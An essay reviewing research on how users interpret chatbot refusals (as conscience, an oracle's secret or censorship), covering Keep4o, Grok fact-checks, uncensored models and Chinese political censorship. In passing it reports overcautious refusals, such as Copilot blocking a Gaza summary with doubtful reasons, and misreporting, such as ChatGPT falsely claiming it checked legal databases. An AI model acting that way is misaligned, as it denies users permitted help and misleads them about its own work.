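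Autonomy consistently made AI seem more threatening, though only slightly, whereas sentience did so in just one of the three experiments that tested it. A user might agree that the chatbot refused of its own accord and find that alarming, a possibility the two explanations leave out. The people Banks interviewed were similarly alarmed when an AI locked a worker out of everything but work.

Pauketat and colleagues did not include refusals, but a small change to their story would add them. In one version, Corion would decline to help a customer, and in another it would want to help but the boss would forbid it. Participants who had read about an autonomous or a sentient Corion could then say which refusal bothered them more, and on whose behalf.

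### Robots that decline orders

Researchers were studying refusals by machines before chatbots were in wide use. In 2014 Briggs and Scheutz published experiments on robots that protested or showed distress at people's orders. A year later they set out reasons for a robot to reject an order, from physical inability to moral objection. Jackson, Wen and Williams write in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019) that this work dealt more with whether a robot should refuse than with how it should phrase the refusal.

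Jackson and colleagues therefore tested the wording. They showed 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot for a hint about how to win or asked it to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asked whether the student should really be requesting this or rebuked the student, for example by saying "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

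Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and they liked the robot less afterwards. They thought it was about right for the wallet request. The mild question may have been too gentle for the wallet request, but it did not make the robot less likeable. The researchers concluded that a robot should err on the gentle side when it is unsure how serious a request is.

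So whether people see a rebuke as conscience or a snub seems to depend partly on whether the user deserved it. The tenant knows her request is more like asking for a hint, but the operator has to consider that it could be like asking about the wallet. She and the company could agree about when a rebuke is fair and still disagree about hers. The participants were also watching someone else get told off, and would probably have been less forgiving if they had been the student.

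A newer study suggests that a refusal doesn't need to sound human for people to approve of it. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated an earlier laboratory experiment online, with 200 people instead of 31 students. In their videos, a robot helps two people build circuits. When one of them leaves, the other asks the robot to do something wrong, from tampering with the codes that determine their pay to playing a prank. Participants preferred refusals in direct, formal language to indirect or chummy ones, which included terms of endearment and passive-aggressive remarks. They described the indirect replies as uncanny or irritating.

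This counts against the idea that people will respect a chatbot's refusals more if it is more personable. But neither study included a question about how much of a mind people saw in the robot. Participants may have been objecting to overfamiliarity itself, as they might in a message from a bank.

### The curious mind

Developers promote curiosity in their chatbots, and people find it convincing. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had begun training its models for traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Elon Musk launched xAI, the company behind Grok, in July 2023, saying he wanted a "maximally curious" AI instead of one with morality programmed into it. He argued that an AI that curious would find humanity too interesting to harm.

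These descriptions cover how the companies want their models to behave, and don't settle whether a model wants to know anything. But the behaviour is persuasive. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports a survey that asked 1,024 people in many countries what would convince them that an AI was conscious. Unprompted questions suggesting genuine curiosity would be somewhat or very convincing to 58.3%, learning and adapting over time to 54.3%, talk of its own goals to 49.5%, and statements of empathy to 36.5%. The tenant may be more likely to see a mind in a chatbot that asks what sort of lock it is than in one that says it's sorry she is stuck outside.

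Limits on a curious mind may seem worse than limits on a device. A limit on a copier frustrates only its user, but a limit on a curious chatbot seems to frustrate the chatbot as well, and people tend to think badly of anyone who forbids questions. Curiosity also makes a refusal look out of character. A mind that loves questions should want to discuss how a pin lock works, so if it won't, the obvious explanation is that somebody stopped it. Caution seems more natural in a mind known for being thoughtful. If developers' descriptions reach their users, people who have heard that Grok is curious and free of programmed morals should be quicker to suspect that it has been silenced than people who have heard that Claude is curious and thoughtful. Researchers don't seem to have tested this.

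The experiment with Corion comes closest, because its example of autonomy also describes curiosity. In the example, Corion feels a breeze, stops its calculations to read about wind and heat, and then keeps reading about the world for a long time. People who read this version were more inclined to say that AI systems deserve respect. But they also read seven statements about Corion's independence, so the effect may have had little to do with its curiosity.

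Even if a chatbot is curious, it also doesn't follow that a policy refusal gags it. Curiosity is a desire to find things out, while a refusal limits what the chatbot tells other people. A chemist can be fascinated by explosives and still not explain them to a stranger. Declining to tell the tenant how to pick a lock doesn't reduce whatever interest the chatbot has in locks. A rule against asking questions or exploring a topic would be a better example of restraining a curious mind.

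### The protest over GPT-4o

The largest public dispute over a chatbot that people regarded as a mind began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August.

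About 13% of the posts described dependence on the model for work, and about 27% described attachment to it. Another 59% fitted none of the study's categories. Among the rest, about two thirds expressed attachment. Some people had named their companion. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," meaning that the character existed only in that model.

The protest shows people explaining what a company had done to something they saw as a mind, though it was not about refusals. One post asked others not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." This is the reasoning behind the gag explanation, which blames the company rather than the chatbot. Another post from the same nine days of protest accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions, and even daring to make demands", which treats the new model as a rude person responsible for its own behavior.

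Lai tested whether attachment explained the whole protest. If it did, the angriest demands should have come with the most grief. Lai searched the posts for language about losing a choice and graded how strong it was, then checked each post for protest about rights, consent and having a say, and for protest about grief, friendship and betrayal.

| Language about losing a choice | Posts | Protest about rights | Protest about the relationship |
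|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that described the change as forced were more than three times as likely as the others to talk about rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. This suggests that attachment isn't the whole explanation, since people could be angry about the forced change whether they had lost a friend or a work tool. One person's complaint, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," fits the tool view. Reactance would also predict this complaint, because users had been free to choose a model and lost that freedom overnight.

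The jump rests on only 16 of 31 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive. All the posts came from 381 accounts, about four posts each, so a few determined people could have produced much of the pattern. The words "forced" and "rights" also came from the same short posts, and someone who uses one may well use the other. The study shows that anger about choice and grief about the model were partly separate. Its evidence that forced change caused the protest is weaker.

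People's ideas about what GPT-4o was may have limited what they could do about losing it. An earlier study by Banks, which Lai discusses, followed users of the companion app Soulmate when it shut down. Some thought their companion was portable and tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought it existed only in that app and mourned it as dead. Lai argues that #Keep4o users mostly held the second view. If Rui could exist only in GPT-4o, moving to a rival was pointless, and users could only pressure OpenAI. This is some of the best evidence that beliefs about what an AI is can shape people's reactions, though it concerns losing a chatbot altogether rather than being refused by one.

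A 2023 change at Replika was closer to a policy refusal. The company removed erotic role play from its companions overnight. According to a study that Lai cites, users treated the change as equivalent to the companion's death and felt grief and betrayal. They knew what their companion had been like before, and that kind of outside information makes a gag seem likely.

### Safety routing and talk of lobotomy

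In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to complaints about GPT-4o's replies in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional subjects, OpenAI's new safety system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The system decided message by message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

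Being routed to a different model can upset users even when nothing is refused. Someone who regards GPT-4o as a friend might confide something painful and get a reply in a different voice. If they don't think to ask which model wrote it, they have only the change of tone to go on, and may conclude that the friend has turned cold. If they later learn about the routing, they will probably stop blaming the friend and start blaming OpenAI, even though the reply itself hasn't changed. One of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed blamed a "safety model" for such a moment without being able to check.

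So disclosure may affect which explanation people choose at least as much as the kind of mind they see in the chatbot does. This is an inference from how the system worked, since the #Keep4o posts predate the routing and no study seems to have measured how users explained the routing.

Users often say that a company has "lobotomised" its chatbot when it makes changes like these. The word was already popular in February 2023, when Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns after the chatbot made some alarming remarks. This metaphor is closer than the gag to what further training does to a model, because a lobotomy damages the mind itself, while a gag leaves it intact and able to speak again once the gag is removed. But it still misleads by implying that there was a healthy mind before the operation.

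It is hard to know how literally people mean it when they talk about a chatbot as a mind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) separates "ironic" attributions of mind, like those we make to characters in a novel, from "unironic" ones that a person would stand by if asked. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was plainly unironic. In 2022 he went public with his belief that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. He also sought a lawyer to represent its interests, and he lost his job. Calling a chatbot lobotomised carries no such risk, and a programmer who says it may only mean that the model has got worse at writing code. The #Keep4o user who wrote "he's not just LLM, code to me" seems to have meant much more than that.

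If asked whom the change had hurt, the programmer would presumably say "me", and the #Keep4o user might well say "him", meaning the chatbot. But Shevlin argues that it is psychologically hard to keep treating a chatbot's mind as a fiction when companies design the chatbot to seem to have one, so a person who starts out talking about its mind as a joke may eventually mean it.

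## Seeing the chatbot as an oracle

A person can have no opinion on whether a chatbot has a mind and still expect it to know things. Applied to a refusal, this oracle view leads to an accusation in four steps:

1. The chatbot has the answer.
2. It has no interests or biases, so left to itself it would report the answer.
3. It has not reported the answer.
4. So something is making it withhold a truth that exists.

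The tenant can reach this conclusion just by believing that the chatbot contains a correct description of how to open her lock, even if she doesn't think it has qualms or wants to speak. She would probably be right about the description, because people have published explanations of simple pin locks for decades, and a language model is likely to have learned the method.

A chatbot that knows an answer isn't necessarily wrong to withhold it, just as a locksmith isn't necessarily wrong to refuse to teach lock-picking at the door. A tenant who calls the refusal unjustified must also believe that she is entitled to whatever the chatbot knows.

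### Whether there is an answer to withhold

The oracle view credits a chatbot with competence and sincerity, the two qualities philosophers usually expect of a trustworthy witness. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot has neither, because both require beliefs, which it lacks in the usual sense. Magnus cites the case of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, although it had no way of consulting any. A chatbot that can search the web could now look the cases up, so the example gives weaker support to Magnus's conclusion that a chatbot can't be an authority. The argument about belief doesn't depend on the example, though. If it is right, a chatbot can't strictly withhold a truth either, because that would mean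 keeping back something it believes.

The tenant could reply that, whatever the chatbot believes, it would have given her correct instructions if the company hadn't trained it to decline. It is reasonable to say that the chatbot "has" the answer in that sense, but this doesn't work for every question. Lin points out that a model learns a probability distribution over possible continuations of a text, and that any one reply is a sample from it. If the tenant could ask an unrestricted model about her lock a hundred times, the replies would probably agree on the essentials. On a disputed question they might not, and then the chatbot would have no single answer to withhold.

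404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* describes ChatGPT refusing to answer why some races have lower IQs than others, a question that assumes they do. The reporter also asked two models trained not to refuse. One replied that there was "some evidence" for the claim, and the other that scientific research did not support it. Both models are old and small, but anyone who turned to them thinking ChatGPT was hiding the truth would have gotten contradictory answers.

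Sometimes a model does have an answer, but the answer is false. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten provably false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In an earlier test, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed that China had flown military aid to Iran during the war of June 2025. Six repeated this false claim as fact. Replying "I can't confirm that" would have been more accurate and would not have withheld any true information.

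### Whether it reports without bias

Lin's point that models have no neutral core is also a reason to doubt that a chatbot would report the truth if left to itself. Companies can train the same base model in different ways, and it is hard to say which resulting version would count as untouched.

Chatbots also contradict one another. On X, Elon Musk's social network, users can tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer, and in 2025 they could do the same with a bot from the AI search company Perplexity. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared the two bots' verdicts on posts that both had rated. The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. These disagreements may reflect error more than bias, but they mean a user can't trust both bots to report the facts accurately.

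Operators also intervene when they don't like the answers. After Grok posted offensive remarks on X in 2025, xAI announced that it was removing them and had taken steps to ban hate speech before Grok posts. According to CBS News, the same statement described the company as "training only truth-seeking", while Musk blamed the remarks on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". If prompts can push Grok into making such remarks and xAI can then train it out of them, its answers depend on more than the facts.

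### How an oracle's refusal might look

Someone who ignores these problems should react badly to both main kinds of refusal. If the tenant asks which locksmith is still open and the chatbot replies that it can't find out, she will think it is being evasive, because she assumes it knows. If it declines to explain the lock for safety reasons, she will think it is keeping a secret. Such a person may also prefer a confident wrong answer to none, as Nahar and colleagues' participants did. But people in general showed that preference, so it isn't specific to the oracle view.

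The oracle view should matter less when the user wants the chatbot to make something, because a chatbot that won't write a rude joke isn't withholding a fact about the world. People who hold the view should therefore mind that refusal no more than others do, but mind a refusal to answer a question about history or medicine more. People who see the chatbot as a tool should object to both refusals, which would help to tell the two groups apart.

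Conversely, a person who sees the chatbot as an oracle may trust its refusals as well as its answers. If it says that there is no reliable information, they would presumably believe it, and if it says that an answer would be dangerous, they would take that as an impartial judgment.

The two predictions conflict because the oracle view combines a belief about how much the chatbot knows with a belief about how fairly it reports. People can hold one belief without the other, and the two beliefs suggest different interpretations of the same reply.

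| What the user believes | "I couldn't find reliable information" | "I can't help with that, because it could be dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| It knows almost everything | It is dodging the question | It is keeping the answer secret |
| It reports without bias | Nobody really knows | The request really is risky |

When the chatbot refuses, someone who holds both beliefs has to either give one up or blame an outsider, such as the operator. A survey that asked only how much people trust chatbots' answers could not show which they would do.

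### The belief that machines are objective

Communication researchers began studying the belief that machines are impartial long before chatbots became popular. S. Shyam Sundar called this mental rule of thumb the machine heuristic. Waddell (2025), in *The effects of AI attribution, source priming, and story topic*, quotes Sundar's 2008 statement that if a machine chose a news story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". People can apply this rule without any theory of how the machine works, so it is a simpler belief than a folk theory.

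*Machine heuristic* presents a scale that researchers at Pennsylvania State University developed to measure this heuristic, using three studies with 1,129 people in total. They first asked 270 people open questions and wrote survey items from the replies and their own definition. They then gave the items to 448 others and used factor analysis to group the items. They define the heuristic as a shortcut based on the assumption that machines perform better than people. This covers both accuracy and fairness, so a high score wouldn't show which of the table's two beliefs a person holds.

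The belief can affect behaviour. In an experiment that Penn State describes, people booked travel through either a computerised or a human agent. Those who trusted machines were much more likely to give their credit card number to the computerised agent. This supports the idea that people see machines as having no motives of their own, and so no reason to steal. The result doesn't show whether they would accept a machine's refusal.

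Research on fact-checking comes closer to that question. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 291 US adults into six groups. Each group saw misinformation flagged by either a human or an AI, based on evidence, on typical features of fake news, or on an undisclosed method. People trusted the fact-checker more when the interface led them to apply the positive machine heuristic. So believing that a machine is accurate can make people more willing to accept an unwelcome verdict, as the opposite prediction suggests. But a flag still gives the reader an answer, which a refusal does not.

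The machine heuristic also has a negative version, the assumption that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, a study of content moderation, Molina and Sundar (2022) found that individual differences related to trust helped predict whether people would assume this or assume that machines are more accurate and precise than humans.

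Both assumptions could influence how people see a refusal. People may trust a machine on a matter of fact, such as whether a locksmith is open, but under the negative heuristic they assume that it can't judge a person's motives, such as whether the tenant might be a burglar. A person could therefore believe the chatbot when it says that it doesn't know and dismiss it when it says that a request is dangerous. Molina and Sundar didn't study refusals, so this is an inference from how people think about machines that remove posts.

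### Literacy and magic

If the oracle view comes from not knowing how chatbots work, people who know less about AI should hold it more often. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) seems to support this. It found that people with less objective knowledge of AI were usually keener to use it. The result surprised most of the people the researchers had asked to predict it, including all 36 executives at a European insurance company.

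The evidence comes from seven studies. One compared 27 countries using an index of AI skills and an Ipsos survey of attitudes to AI products, and found that countries with more AI skills were less receptive to the products. Adjusting for life expectancy, education and income weakened the link by about 40% but did not eliminate it. In another study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and rated how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 for none of it to 5 for handing in its text unchanged. On average, ten more correct answers went with a rating about half a point lower.

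Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. When AI writes a poem or predicts whether a joke is funny, people who don't know how it works may think it must have feelings or a sense of humour, and they feel awe. People who know about training data and pattern matching feel less awe, just as a conjuring trick inspires less awe in someone who knows how it works. In a study of 1,006 people representative of the US population, those who knew less about AI saw it as more magical, and this accounted for part of their preference for having AI do a task instead of a human. In a second study, of 1,000 people, the sense of magic led to awe, which was associated with interest in AI products.

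People who knew less about AI thought it was less capable and feared it more, yet still wanted to use it. Evidently, people can find AI magical without thinking that it knows everything. This counts against the idea that people with little AI literacy see chatbots as oracles and will be the angriest when one refuses.

The link between AI literacy and preference for AI also depends on the type of task. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer an AI or a human for each of ten tasks. People with less literacy were again keener on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotions. For tasks that need only abilities shared with machines, such as logic or calculation, people with more literacy were keener. Looking up a fact is closer to calculation than to writing a love poem, so the people most willing to consult a chatbot for facts may be those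 who understand it fairly well. In the survey that Mishra reanalysed, regular users were also about as likely as everyone else to pick the database answer, which suggests that the oracle view isn't mainly a beginner's mistake.

Tully and colleagues didn't study refusals, but their idea of magic suggests a separate reason for disappointment. Someone in awe of what a chatbot can do may be startled when it can't tell them something ordinary, such as a shop's opening hours.

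### Asking Grok whether something is true

The way people use chatbots on X looks like strong evidence that many treat them as authorities. Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, about 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site was a question about whether a post was true. Over Grok's first three months, activity on Community Notes, X's system for letting users correct posts, fell below the level researchers had projected from earlier trends.

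However, asking a question doesn't mean believing the reply. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 requests in many languages from the first three months. They classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something and 36.6% as other requests for information. About 77% of users tagged Grok only once, which looks more like curiosity than a habit of consulting an authority. Some requests are a way of mocking someone in public. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used a language model to judge the sincerity of 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. The model classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

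Wack and Warren also recorded Grok's answers to 24,439 posts. Grok judged 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to give a verdict on only 2.1%. It named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers, mentioned unspecified reports or searches in 59.8%, and offered no evidence in 9.8%. People who believe these answers are therefore mostly trusting Grok rather than a source they can check.

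Grok may decline too rarely. Wack and Warren cite updated figures from Renault and colleagues, who had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). If trained people disagree about four posts in ten, many of these posts have no clear verdict, and a bot that gives a plain "true" or "false" for nearly eight in ten is probably overconfident about some of them. The comparison is rough because the agreement rates and the eight-in-ten figure come from different posts and different versions of Grok.

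Chatbots can make serious errors about breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok's verdicts were often inaccurate and contradicted one another. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also confirmed the false story about Chinese military aid that NewsGuard tested, and the Perplexity account cited "multiple credible reports". In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began routinely putting neutrally worded questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing its own findings, and it recorded multiple errors.

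These verdicts influence what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a chatbot's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But an older experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that a model's fact-checks could leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

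People may also take correction better from a bot. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared corrections in five heated areas of misinformation. Corrections made by calling on Grok drew no personal attacks, while people who corrected others directly often met with hostility. This fits the idea that a machine's "no" seems impartial, but people may also see no point in insulting a bot. The study reports an association, not a causal effect.

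Other research suggests that people's trust in a chatbot's advice depends on what the chatbot says about that advice. In-Mind describes an experiment in which people estimated numbers with help from ChatGPT and gave its advice more weight than their own first estimates. They gave it even more weight when it came with an explanation, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. If people respond to refusals in the same way, those who see the chatbot as an oracle may accept "I don't know" when it says where it looked, and suspect evasion when it doesn't.

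### Selling truth

Some operators encourage the oracle view. In April 2023 Musk told Fox News that ChatGPT had been trained to say "untruthful things" and promised an alternative called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. The idea became Grok, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. xAI's *Our Mission* more modestly describes the company's aim as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe", which suggests research more than a machine that already has the answers.

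Grok's description of itself is also more modest. *You know nothing, Grok*, by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, reports that when the site asked whether Grok was dependable for fact-checks, Grok replied that it was not "a fully dependable standalone source".

Companies that call a chatbot "truth-seeking" promise unbiased answers, while those that call it "uncensored" promise that nobody is making it withhold anything. Venice, which sells access to models with few restrictions, markets them as uncensored. OpenRouter, a service that offers Venice's model, advertises the model's "censorship refusal rate" of 2.2% in *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The label counts every refusal as censorship before a customer has seen one, and the rate measures how often the model answers, not how often its answers are true.

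The summary of *The Future of AI*, a 2024 Devcon talk by Venice's chief operating officer, goes further and calls uncensored, decentralised AI "impervious to political fancy and ideology". Removing refusals doesn't guarantee this. Venice made its model by further training one from the French company Mistral, so it replaced one set of trained habits with another. Dataconomy reports that Venice adds no restrictions beyond those inherent in its base models, so any slants in those models may remain.

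Venice's founder, by contrast, said in an interview with BitCourier (2025) that truth emerges from "the free competition of ideas". On this view, no single chatbot is an oracle, and users should be free to consult several and decide for themselves. This is closer to the tool view, and it is the better argument for Venice's product because it holds even if the model is often wrong.

There is little evidence of how these slogans change what users expect. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers of research by Tully and colleagues, warns that stressing AI's "magic" may encourage people to use it but also lead them to overestimate it. That is a plausible inference from the research, but none of its seven studies tested an advertising claim.

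The nearest test is part of an experiment by Renault and colleagues. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Outside the experiment, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Years of advertising Grok as truth-seeking therefore don't seem to have convinced everyone that it is impartial. But Grok's name also brings to mind Musk and his politics, so the experiment can't isolate the slogan's effect. It does suggest that many people judge a chatbot's impartiality partly by who runs it, and they may judge its refusals the same way.

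## When people call a refusal censorship

People who judge a chatbot by who runs it may also suspect that its refusals serve the operator's interests. Many users call refusals censorship. They use the word for cases as different as a blocked love scene and a refusal to discuss a jailed dissident.

### What the charge claims

Censorship attribution means explaining a refusal as someone's illegitimate suppression of information or expression. It combines four claims:

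1. The chatbot could have given the answer.
2. Someone deliberately stopped it.
3. Their motive was illegitimate, such as hiding wrongdoing or silencing an opinion.
4. The user has no way to contest the decision.

Some refusals have causes other than censorship. A chatbot that doesn't know which locksmith is open can't answer, and it has nothing to suppress. If a filter mistakes an innocent question for a dangerous one, the refusal is an error, because whoever wrote the filter didn't mean to block that question. If the operator blocks instructions for making a weapon because it wants to prevent deaths, most people would call that ordinary moderation.

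People can call a refusal censorship even if users can contest it, since a state censor with an appeals office is still a censor. But an appeal might reveal that the refusal was a mistake, or what the rule behind it is for. Users who can't appeal have to guess at the motive.

The tenant could support most of her claim that the refusal was censorship. The chatbot has probably learned how a pin lock works, the operator trained it or set a filter to decline such questions, and the one-sentence reply gave her no way to object. But the operator probably wanted to avoid helping burglars or being sued for helping them. A company that worries too much about lawsuits is timid, but it isn't hiding anything about locks. She can fairly complain that the moderation is overcautious without calling it censorship.

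Refusing a political request comes closer to censorship. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise an article and a report about AI in the war in Gaza, including Israel's Project Lavender, citing "blocked content". Copilot declined again when El Touny repeated the request later, and gave fuller reasons only after further prompting. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok wrote summaries.

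The other chatbots completed the task, so it was possible, and the repeated refusal makes a one-off glitch unlikely. The motive is harder to establish. El Touny argues that companies avoid politically volatile subjects to protect their reputations, but also allows that violent images in the article may have triggered a filter against distressing material. That would be ordinary, if heavy-handed, moderation. El Touny suggests a warning or an age check, either of which would have dealt with the distress and still let the user have the summary.

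El Touny writes that the refusal "felt less like protection and more like censorship". The feeling is easy to understand, because governments and companies may have reasons to keep people from reading about AI in a war. By contrast, nobody gains much by keeping the tenant ignorant about locks.

### Refusals with a censor behind them

In China, users have less need to guess because the rules are public. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public. The country's internet regulator audits how chatbots answer political questions and has reported that companies strengthened their filters during a 2025 campaign.

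Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how often chatbots refuse questions about Chinese politics. They wrote 145 questions based on events that China had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

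Among the American models, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that its makers call "uncensored" had the highest refusal rate. This is probably because Pan and Xu counted short replies containing phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, so their count includes some cases where the model couldn't answer.

Chinese models might also refuse more for reasons unrelated to censorship. They might be weaker, for example, or their makers might serve customers with different tastes. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that a censored Chinese search engine does cover. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A weak or generally cautious model would have refused them too.

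They also asked the same questions in English, to test whether the models had simply learned from censored Chinese text. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, possibly because the tested version predates the 2023 measures or because of its academic origins.

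Pan and Xu caution that a comparison at particular moments can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. But together with the published rules and the regulator's own reports, the comparison makes it very likely that someone deliberately stopped many of these answers. Whether the motive was illegitimate is a political judgement, and the Chinese government would say it wasn't. But most people would call a state's orders to keep quiet about its prisoners censorship.

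Some of the answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with between 6% and 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. Some of these will be ordinary mistakes. A user who asked in order to find out who Liu was probably won't notice the falsehood, so the people who lose most from censorship may be the least likely to complain about it.

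Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages, and only the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally China's Wenxiaoyan, gave stock replies. All the models also gave refusals whose wording varied.

The Russian models refused most often when the question was in Russian or was about someone born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, another Chinese model, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. A company could produce much the same pattern by obeying its government or by avoiding controversy at home, so refusal counts can't show which models are subject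 to government censorship.

Noels and colleagues call all such refusals "hard censorship", but explain that they use the word loosely because an outsider often can't tell whether anyone intended the restriction. Some of the refusals whose wording varied only meant that the model didn't know the politician. Sellers of "uncensored" models use the word just as loosely. A user who reads that a chatbot "censors" 3% of questions may assume a motive that nobody has demonstrated.

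The researchers also looked for "soft censorship", in which a model answers but leaves out praise or accusations that at least 80% of the models mention. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but omitted a lot. The measure is rough, because models that write shorter answers will leave out more, and the models agreed on any praise or accusations for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. Still, it covers a kind of suppression that refusal counts and most users would miss.

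American companies face no equivalent rules, but their chatbots' refusals can change without notice. The audit in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* had models repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues every two weeks in summer 2025. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. But GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks in August, while GPT-5's didn't rise.

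In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, though it had refused none before. GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose to 30% soon afterwards. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the page on abortion another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and never repeated the text, but it always repeated an unrelated page about skilled workers. Texas legislators passed a bill that week allowing people to sue distributors of abortion medication. OpenAI had announced no change of policy, so the researchers could only speculate about a connection.

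The reasons the models gave were often doubtful. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs partly because of its length, although it had repeated more than 380 longer pages. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page about the Weinstein effect, the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, because the allegations might be defamatory. The researchers call this a risk of "collateral censorship", where a company suppresses lawful speech to avoid being sued. The public loses the information even though the company has nothing of its own to hide.

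These findings probably overstate how much information users lost, because few people ask a chatbot to repeat a Wikipedia page word for word, and a model that declines often offers a summary.

### Missing reasons and missing appeals

People suspected hidden censors long before chatbots became popular. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation on social media about how they thought it worked and how they had sought redress. West found that the effects of moderation went well beyond freedom of expression, and argued that it should educate users instead of punishing them.

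The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes research on people who believe a platform is secretly hiding their posts. Some of them test one another's suspicions and share the results, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". El Touny did something similar by giving the same request to four chatbots. Suzor, West and colleagues argued that outsiders need large amounts of data, not just explanations of individual decisions, to understand a moderation system as a whole. Regular audits of chatbots now supply a little of that data.

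A social media platform that removes a post suppresses the user's own words, whereas a chatbot that refuses a request withholds words that nobody has written yet. The chatbot's user can still say whatever she likes, so she can complain only that she was denied information. The distinction is less clear for a novelist who writes with a chatbot, because the missing text would have been part of the novelist's own work.

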